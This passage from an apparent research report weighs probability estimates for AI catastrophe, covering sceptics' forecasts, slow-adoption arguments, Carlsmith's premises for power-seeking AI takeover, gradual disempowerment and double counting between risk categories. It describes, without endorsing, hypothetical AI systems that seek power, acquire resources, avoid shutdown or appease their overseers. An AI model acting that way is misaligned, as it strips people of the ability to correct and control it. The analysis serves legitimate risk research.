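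## The view that both risks are small or that institutions will adapt

Davidson, Kulveit and those who agree with them all expect AI to replace most human work fairly soon. Sceptics doubt this, or think people would respond long before they lost control. Few sceptics have published a probability for structural catastrophe, so the best numerical evidence of their views comes from a project about existential catastrophe in general.

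### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to work out why they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

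The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Another participant had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it.

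The two groups probably didn't disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. In regular video calls, they had to summarise each other's views, and they did it well. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group answered that survival also requires many things to go right, that nobody knows how to solve alignment, and that commercial incentives make AI companies careless. Competition therefore came up mainly as a reason someone might build a misaligned system.

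The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were expected to narrow it even less, although those effects would be among the first signs of gradual disempowerment.

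The definition of catastrophe helps explain this, because it includes gradual disempowerment only if that ends in extinction or collapse. The sceptics' 0.12% has the same limit. Critch's industrial dehumanization does end in extinction, and he expects most of it to be over by 2050, so the median sceptic would have to give it a probability of no more than 0.12%, about one four-hundredth of Critch's 50%.

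### What the sceptics expect after 2100

The groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, or people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10. The medians were as follows.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
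| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' medians, like those in the 2020 survey, don't sum exactly. In the last row, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when things would go wrong and how badly.

None of these outcomes is itself a loss of influence. Rosenberg and colleagues came closer to measuring that by asking when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, so the median sceptic expects humans to lose their dominant position eventually, though three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants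 didn't regard such a displacement as a bad outcome.

The date of 2450 is surprising because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They thought some important tasks would still need people, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20.4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that society would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to close the gap between what AI can do and what people let it do, and it is hard to see what would keep it open for 350 years. The Forecasting Research Institute listed the sceptics' long gap as a question for further research.

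These forecasts are from 2023, and AI has since progressed faster than many forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's importance between summer 2025 and spring 2026. They now give about a one-in-three chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as electricity, a 23% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 8.5% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. But 70% of them expect its overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive.

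### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a fuller argument for gradual change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they accept that AI could transform the economy. They expect the change to take decades because, after a method is invented, companies have to build products from it and people have to reorganise their work around those products.

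Electric power was available for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

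Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Readers who accept their whole account could still put the risk of a structural catastrophe at 1% or 20%, depending on how bad they think the less likely outcomes are. The essay covers AI progress only up to a certain level, and the authors say they do not know what comes after it.

People who expect gradual disempowerment can also accept that adoption will be slow, since their scenario doesn't need a sudden jump. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption is a good reason to lower an estimate of catastrophe by 2040, but it lowers an estimate with no deadline only if people use the extra time to protect themselves.

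### Control, regulation and competition

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will adapt. They see no need to give a very capable system much power, and they would limit what it can access, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Market forces would drive most of this change, they argue, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

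The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, objects that nobody has explained why AI could not also manage other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a person to approve every decision usually fails, because either the person approves decisions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. They think lighter forms of oversight will avoid this problem, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken those too. The commercial case for human control also depends on AI being unreliable, so it should weaken as AI improves.

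The sceptics have a better answer on competition between companies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, and regulators stopped them by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Uber's fatal crash to show how competition encourages risk-taking, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Uber and its rival Cruise both lost ground after giving in to this pressure. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence. Waymo, which had been more cautious, became the market leader. Tesla had also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but it was too early to say how much this would cost the company.

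These cases are less reassuring about gradual disempowerment. A crash harms identifiable people at a known time, and a regulator has authority over all the competitors. A company that replaces its managers with AI that does the job well hurts no customers and breaks no safety rules. Competing states have no regulator above them, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Their examples justify a lower estimate for catastrophes caused by unsafe products than for those caused by AI that works properly.

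### Property and votes

Sceptics can also point out that people do not need wages to have an income. Jedlička cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects the gap between capital and labour income to widen. But governments can tax capital, and voters who had lost their jobs would have good reason to demand it. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and then disappear. If the economy has grown tenfold in the meantime, a tax of 6% of output would replace them in full. If it has only doubled, the tax would have to be 30%, which is high but not unprecedented.

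This argument partly conflicts with the one from slow adoption. Fast growth makes it cheap to compensate people but leaves little time to pass the laws. If growth is slow, governments have more time, but they need higher taxes, which the owners of AI have more reason to fight.

Kulveit and colleagues would add that a vote is worth less once the state no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes. If so, much depends on whether voters secure their claims while they are still needed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one concerned participant suggested that if AI progress is smooth, there may be many AI systems with different interests, and these might uphold the existing social and economic order because none is strong enough to overturn it. That would make property safer, but the benefit would go to whoever owned it at the time.

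Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could take over the state's work so completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If a government always needs human officials, those officials can still refuse orders. But officials also keep their posts in Kulveit's scenario, where they approve decisions they no longer really make.

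### The record of earlier automation

Most people once did manual work, and their descendants found other jobs when machines took it over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue, because automating a task makes it cheap and people then move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Radiology is a popular example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a claim he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

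The example shows that people can keep a job when AI does part of it, but gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do nearly all of it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that automating ever larger portions of human occupations would itself be highly abnormal. According to theahura, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything better than people can, which would leave no jobs. That goes too far, since the sceptics in the 2023 project thought AI would outperform people at nearly everything and still expected the remaining tasks to keep people in charge for centuries. But their confidence does depend on those tasks being important enough to give people bargaining power.

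### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Neither author has given up the "normal technology" view as AI has improved, but they now state more conditions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the view holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't believe any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

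In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson and agree with him that AI has so far affected the labour market slowly. Thompson had pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse of work, but much weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, which could look the same in its early years.

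Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in the essay that slow adoption does not protect society against misuse, because attackers needn't wait for organisations to change their habits. They also doubt the US federal government's ability to do the ordinary work of making society more resilient, such as passing laws, funding defences and coordinating agencies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still regard institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. Even if institutions can adapt, a low estimate of structural risk also requires confidence that they will.

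### If people fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues against the slow route on different grounds. He finds it implausible that AI would keep advancing smoothly while it disrupted people's jobs, politics and family lives. One model he criticises openly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He expects societies to split, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology and radicals who have lost theirs. The workers threatened today include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than nineteenth-century machine-breakers were.

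People would also react to what they expected AI to do. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, the belief that superhuman AI is near could cause a political upheaval before any such system exists. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to change how AI is developed, used or governed. Predicting a technological singularity could then lead people to prevent it.

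Countries would also react differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they call it global and permanent. A country that kept people in charge might help others recover. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such a country to fall behind economically and militarily, so the objection holds only if the country could withstand falling behind or persuade its rivals to keep people in charge too.

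Jedlička gives no probabilities, and his argument lowers the chance of a quiet slide much more clearly than the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the slow route would have a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if nobody resisted. If serious conflict interrupts it half the time, and half of those conflicts win lasting protection for people, the chance becomes

40% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 30%.

The probability of quiet disempowerment has fallen from 40% to 20%, but failed resistance adds 10%, for a total of 30%. Conflict could also ruin futures that would otherwise have gone well. If it did so in 5 cases out of 100, the total would rise to 35%.

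Jedlička allows for such failures, since a government that suppresses a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. If rulers deliberately used those forces to keep power, many researchers would count the result as a human power grab, so the structural estimate would fall even though people had lost their influence. Jedlička also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time because they often have before.

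The argument is weaker against misaligned takeover, which Jedlička says could happen independently of public debate. A backlash that stopped AI development in time would prevent both kinds of catastrophe. But a takeover might come before most people saw any reason to protest, whereas under gradual disempowerment they would have years to react as they lost jobs and influence.

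## Why the slow route is hard to split into premises

Most of the estimates described so far are single judgements about a whole outcome. When Critch gives 50% to industrial dehumanization and a sceptic gives close to 0%, the figures alone don't show which part of the story the two disagree about. Premise decomposition can show this by splitting a risk into steps, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for misaligned takeover in 2021. There seems to be no comparable calculation for gradual disempowerment.

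### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely AI systems with three properties were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

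| Premise, assuming those above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
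| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Modest increases in the probabilities of the first five premises, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to double the earlier total.

Carlsmith's figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the method makes it easier to disagree about a specific premise, which is largely why he gave numbers. A reader who thinks that AI progress since 2021 has settled the first premise can replace 65% with 100%, keep the other figures and get 8% overall. If a reader doubts the fourth premise, the discussion can turn to whether society would respond to earlier, smaller accidents.

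The method works here because a takeover has an identifiable agent, so Carlsmith can say which systems he means and ask what they would do. The steps also come in a natural order, since nobody can deploy a system before someone can build it, and a system has to seek power before it can take any. The outcome either happens or doesn't, and the $1 trillion damage threshold makes the fourth premise a yes-or-no question too.

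Even so, much of the difficulty remains when the misalignment argument is split into premises, so the contrast with the slow route is one of degree. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He gives a single probability, 40%, to the fifth premise, which covers the whole struggle between society and the misaligned systems. He finds that struggle difficult to analyse in any detail because it would involve so many actors and feedback loops.

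Carlsmith's estimate also excludes catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, so his low total is not evidence that gradual disempowerment through obedient AI is unlikely.

### Five conditions for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make their case in six claims and don't assign a probability to any of them. Rearranging their argument gives five conditions that would together amount to an existential catastrophe. The numbers below are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

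| Condition, assuming those above it | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outcompetes people in almost all roles | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nothing effectively restrains the replacement of people | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Human influence depends on people being needed | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| People cannot reverse the loss of influence | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The result is catastrophic | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All five | 17% | 46% |

The product is 0.7⁵ for the first column and 0.7 × 0.9⁴ for the second. A cautious person who treated each condition as a separate open question might well write down the first column. The second would suit someone who thinks the other conditions would probably come true if the first did.

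Feedback between the economy, the state and culture makes the second pattern plausible. If AI has outcompeted people almost everywhere, the companies that supply it have probably had years of growing profits to spend on opposing restraints. If nothing has restrained those companies, the institutions that could reverse the loss are probably weak too. So if the first two conditions are met, the rest should be more likely.

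The order of the conditions is largely arbitrary. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for an occupation because they expect AI to take it over, and firms stop investing in human skills. AI then becomes the better option sooner, so the expectation of replacement helps to bring about the first condition. A ministry might lose the last staff who could run it without AI long before AI can do almost every job. Part of the loss would then be irreversible while the first condition was still false. All five conditions could be partly true at once and become truer together.

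Mathematically, the order of the conditions makes no difference as long as each probability assumes the earlier conditions. Suppose two conditions each have a 70% chance, and either one would make the other 90% likely. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, whichever comes first. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 gives 49%, which is right only if the conditions are independent. In practice, though, the later probabilities are hard to estimate. To estimate the fourth, someone has to picture a world in which the first three conditions are true, and without a sequence of events it is unclear what that world looks like or how long it has been that way.

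How far one failure raises the chance of the next depends on how tightly the parts are connected. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes a chain of connected lakes in which a shift between nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor water passed from one lake to another. Linked systems can also tip all at once, but a change in one part may not spread at all, particularly if the links are weak. The same caution applies to the 0.9s in the second case. It is much easier to show that the economy, the state and culture influence one another than to show that they do so strongly enough to justify those numbers.

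Feedback could also counteract disempowerment, as Jedlička argues. If the loss of jobs and influence provoked enough resistance to cut the probability of the fourth condition from 0.9 to 0.4, the total in the second case would fall from 46% to 20%. Jedlička also expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse, which a single chain of conditions cannot represent. Governments might allow the replacement of people in the 2030s, ban much of it in the 2040s and later allow it again. Carlsmith mentions nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that people have pursued less than the incentives alone would suggest. The second case is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is more accurate than the first.

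### Biases in multi-step estimates

Estimating a probability step by step can distort the total. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls one such error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump's early success was evidence that the later stages would be easier than they had looked. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust their estimates for later stages too little when they only imagine success in the earlier ones.

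He adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list produces a lower total. If someone split each of the five conditions above into two and gave each of the ten parts a probability of 0.7, the total would drop from 17% to under 3% without any new information. A list may also omit other ways of reaching the same outcome.

Carlsmith discusses these problems. He tried to check for them by recasting his argument as three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. He did not think this proved much, because he was used to the six-premise version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

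Not everyone accepts that the method is a fallacy. Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's calculation about cryonics an egregious example, but Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. He wanted to see more cases before anyone condemned the approach. Another commenter remembered top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, using it all the time. In a forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also argued that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things must be true at once.

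A commenter in the same discussion objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith's framing may have introduced a bias. Carlsmith listed what would have to happen for a catastrophe, but he could have asked what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

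The risk estimate can depend heavily on whether the premises list what must go wrong for a catastrophe or what must go right for safety. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 0.7 chance, the risk is 17%. If safety requires five things to go right, each with a 0.7 chance, the chance of safety is 17% and the risk is 83%. For gradual disempowerment, the choice between these framings depends on whether one strong safeguard would be enough to prevent it. On Davidson's argument, it might be, because powerful people with loyal AI advisers could stop the process even after most workers had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think people need to keep their influence over several systems at once, because losing it in one weakens it in the others.

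Other habits can push estimates up. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler presented evidence that people judge an event more probable when a description spells out the event's components.

But the effect seems to depend on the examples. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) asked people questions such as how likely a businessman was to do business with a European country. Naming typical examples of the category didn't change people's estimates, but naming atypical ones lowered them. So describing a structural catastrophe through an unfamiliar example, such as AI systems making culture for one another, could make it seem less likely than giving no example.

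Listing many routes can also make an estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates add up when someone sums the probabilities of many separate routes. If a person listed ten mutually exclusive routes to structural catastrophe and gave each 5% when 2% would be right, the total would be 50% instead of 20%. People seldom do the sum, and more often imply a high total by saying that there are many ways for things to go wrong.

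Vivid detail can have a similar effect, and may have done so in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave a higher estimate on the narrower question. A story about gradual disempowerment can seem more credible when it includes a firm that can no longer afford its staff and a minister who signs whatever the AI has drafted. These details make the story easier to picture, although each one, strictly speaking, makes it less probable.

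Readers can more easily miss a weak step when an argument isn't split into premises. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, the weak step is often the inference that because most people have lost their influence, nobody can restore it. An author who splits the argument into premises at least has to assign a probability to that step.

### What causal models have produced

For decades, engineers have assessed the risk of disasters by splitting them into steps. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced how failures of individual parts and safety systems could combine into a severe nuclear accident, and estimated a probability for each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how well such methods suit AI. These methods assume that people can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is difficult for general-purpose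 AI. Researchers have developed increasingly sophisticated scenarios of AI catastrophe, but have few ways to estimate their probabilities.

This problem also affects estimates of misaligned takeover, but modellers have begun to work on it there. Jackson and colleagues focus on misuse and some forms of loss of control, and they leave labour displacement out of scope. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a harmful sequence begins by the probability that it runs to completion and by the damage it would do. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer samples from the ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses. The team has tested the method mostly on AI-assisted cyberattacks and hopes to extend it to loss of control, but does not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects,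 such as disruption of the labour market. Figures for structural catastrophe are scarce partly because modellers have chosen to study other risks.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes the slow route. He classes sudden loss of control as a linear risk with a single agent and gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk with many. In his pathway for the gradual version, capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. As he describes it, the sequence runs in one direction, which fits poorly with the label "non-linear". He states explicitly that he assigns no probabilities.

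His historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion in US market value. Traders had spent years automating before the crash, so it illustrates how a slow change can make a sudden one possible. But prices rebounded within half an hour, which makes the crash a poor guide to the fourth condition, that people cannot reverse the loss.

Chin's pathway for a takeover is no better supported. He bases it on a work of fiction and notes that arguments for sudden takeover seldom include the physical steps.

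Sienicki and Sienicki set out permanent disempowerment as a separate chain of steps, from the transfer of authority to the loss of any way back. They stress that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not support the whole chain. They also accept that some steps in a path to catastrophe may happen together. Like Chin, they give no probability.

A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, might suit the problem better than a chain. It can show a weak state and a concentrated economy making each other worse. Since its arrows cannot run in a circle, this feedback has to appear as one year's conditions affecting the next year's. Even if each of the five conditions is simply true or false, the model needs 5 × 2⁵ = 160 probabilities when each condition depends on all five from the year before. Jackson and colleagues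 list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the main limits of these networks.

### Estimates without a chain of premises

People can estimate the probability of the slow route without splitting it into premises, as Critch did, although others then find the figure hard to check. The best argument that nobody can quantify it is that experts disagree about how the process would work as well as about the numbers, so they have no agreed list of premises to assign probabilities to. Carlsmith also observes that people's actions often amount to bets about the future even if they refuse to forecast it. A government that lets all its human expertise lapse, for example, is acting as though it will never need it again.

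Simulation is one alternative. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, models people's capacity to challenge AI decisions, C, from one year to the next:

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U).

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI. U is 1 if people's capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Recovery stops being feasible after 15 to 20 years in the baseline case, and after 8 to 50 years under other settings.

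A modeller could turn these dates into a probability by deciding how likely each setting is and counting how often capacity falls too far. But without new protective measures, capacity falls too far within 50 years at every setting Sahoo reports, so the probability for that period would be 100%. This is unsurprising, because capacity in the equation can shrink or stay level but never grow.

Sahoo checks the model against US federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The decline is consistent with the model, but AI had little to do with most of it. Sahoo also gives prevention as about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, but $150 billion was only about 5% of the total. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions but gives little reason to believe them.

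Conditional forecasts avoid the need to model the whole process. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti, who estimated how much the risk of a man-made epidemic would rise if AI enabled a given share of science students to make dangerous viruses. Forecasters could treat gradual disempowerment in the same way. Suppose they gave a 30% chance that most large companies will have stopped requiring human approval for major decisions by 2035. Suppose they also put the risk of eventual catastrophe at 20% if that happens and 3% if it doesn't. The total would be

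0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3% ≈ 8%.

In 2035 everyone could see whether the companies had dropped the requirement. The 20% and the 3% would still be judgements, but people who disagreed about the total would know whether they disagreed about what the companies would do or about the consequences.

Such forecasts need measurable indicators. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes looking for trends that would reveal a loss of human control before its worst effects occur, but says researchers first need a clearer formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

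Choosing the right indicator is hard. According to *Who's in Charge?*, deferring to an AI is not necessarily a sign of disempowerment or even a problem. People who accept most of an AI's advice may be using it well, so if people challenge the advice less often, it could mean either that they have given up or that the advice has improved.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a more exact measure for one person who relies on an AI adviser. The measure is what the person could have achieved alone, judged by their original goals, minus what they can expect to achieve with the adviser. A positive result means the adviser has left them worse off. The paper excludes cases where the AI changes what the person wants. That is a serious gap for society as a whole, because AI's influence on culture is a large part of the worry.

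None of these methods yet gives a probability for gradual disempowerment that deserves much confidence, but that is no reason to treat the risk as either small or large. The death of a language is hard to split into premises for much the same reasons, because it has many causes, speakers gradually stop using the language, and no single event decides the outcome. Yet a language that only a few elderly people speak is almost certain to die out, while Spanish is very unlikely to do so any time soon. Linguists can tell the two cases apart by counting the children learning each language and looking at what happened to similar languages.

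## Overlap and double counting between the two categories

Adding the probabilities for the two routes would overstate the total risk, even if each estimate were reliable, because some catastrophes belong to both. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases an AI system before finishing the safety tests, and the system turns out to have goals of its own and takes control. One researcher will call this a misaligned takeover, while another will blame competition, since without rivals the company would have finished the tests.

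Slower catastrophes raise the same problem. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a scenario much like Critch's industrial dehumanization, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. The companies learned their aims, a loose mixture of profit, size, market share and status, by imitating human executives, and their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Critch and Russell present this "production web" as a case in which nobody in particular is responsible. But they also describe the companies' objectives as misaligned with human survival, so an estimator could count the scenario in either category.

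Sorting catastrophes by speed, as Kasirzadeh does, doesn't separate these causes. The production web is slow but involves misaligned goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war that escalates rapidly even though the drones fighting it do what their governments programmed them to do. The drone fleets enforce "red lines", and each automatic counterattack crosses another line, until nearly everyone is dead.

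### Three rules for assigning a case

Anyone who wants to put each catastrophe in only one category needs a rule for cases that fit both. One option is to classify them by proximate cause, the last decisive step before the harm. In their 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues counted a catastrophe as "war" only if its proximate cause was deliberate human action. The nuclear escalation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe would therefore count as war. If a war only gave misaligned systems an opportunity to act, as it might in Christiano's "bang", the case would belong under influence-seeking AI.

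The survey excluded takeovers from the easy-to-measure scenario, and it also excluded from "misuse" any misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. Some overlap remains. If two countries were already at war for other reasons and one of them released a virus designed with AI, the case could fit both war and misuse.

Critch describes his 50% for industrial dehumanization as "additional", which keeps it separate from his 35% for loss of control. If automated industry poisoned people who had already lost control of AI, he would attribute the deaths to the loss of control rather than to the pollution, their immediate cause, because nobody could have prevented them after that point. He doesn't go further back and consider whether a race caused the loss of control.

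Saeri and colleagues use a root-cause rule, which counts disasters by their earlier causes, for competitive dynamics. They define these dynamics as raising the risk of unsafe releases, so some disasters count toward both their competition and misalignment estimates. The taxonomy behind the study places each documented risk under the most relevant heading, but the headings are not mutually exclusive. For example, Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

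The search for a root cause has no natural stopping point. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because its market prospects were poor. The root cause could be the engineers' fear for their jobs, the chief executive's doubts or the market. Stopping at the engineers' decision is also a problem, because it draws attention to guidelines for engineers and punishment for wrongdoers and away from the incentives engineers face.

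The third rule is to ask which remedy would have prevented the catastrophe. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Bensinger asked about harm that would result from too little technical safety research. Respondents were to compare our future with that of a world that made a huge research effort, such as one where ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, worked on safety for 200 subjective years before anyone built AGI, with nothing else changed. One respondent objected that something else would have to change, because a civilisation willing to stop for that research would also be willing to make its AI less competitive, and that willingness alone could remove most of the danger.

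Another respondent's answer depended on who would use the research. The respondent attributed a 15% risk to the lack of research if the researchers only handed a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might ignore it, and about 30% if the researchers built the AGI themselves. Counting adoption as part of the remedy therefore roughly doubled the risk attributed to the lack of research. Greenblatt's estimate for takeover similarly depends on competition. He would cut it from 40% to perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead.

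The post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* supports this approach, arguing that "structural" is mainly a way of looking at risks and that any risk can have structural causes. If so, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives were better.

More evidence would not show which rule is correct. Saeri and colleagues found a similar problem when experts disagreed about how responsible suppliers of computing power and data are for harm from interacting AI systems. The answer there depends on how much weight someone gives to immediate versus distant causes.

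### Why the parts can exceed the total

Suppose someone gives a 25% probability to catastrophes that need misalignment and 30% to catastrophes that need structural causes such as competition. These figures share a 15% probability of catastrophes that need both, such as the rushed release. Adding 25% and 30% would count the shared cases twice, so the total is

25% + 30% − 15% = 40%.

Of those 40 points, 10 need only misalignment, 15 need only structural causes and 15 need both. If a race comes first in every shared case and a misaligned system does the final damage, the three rules give these figures for the same forecast:

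| Rule | Misalignment | Structural causes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Root cause | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Remedy | 25% | 30% | 55% |

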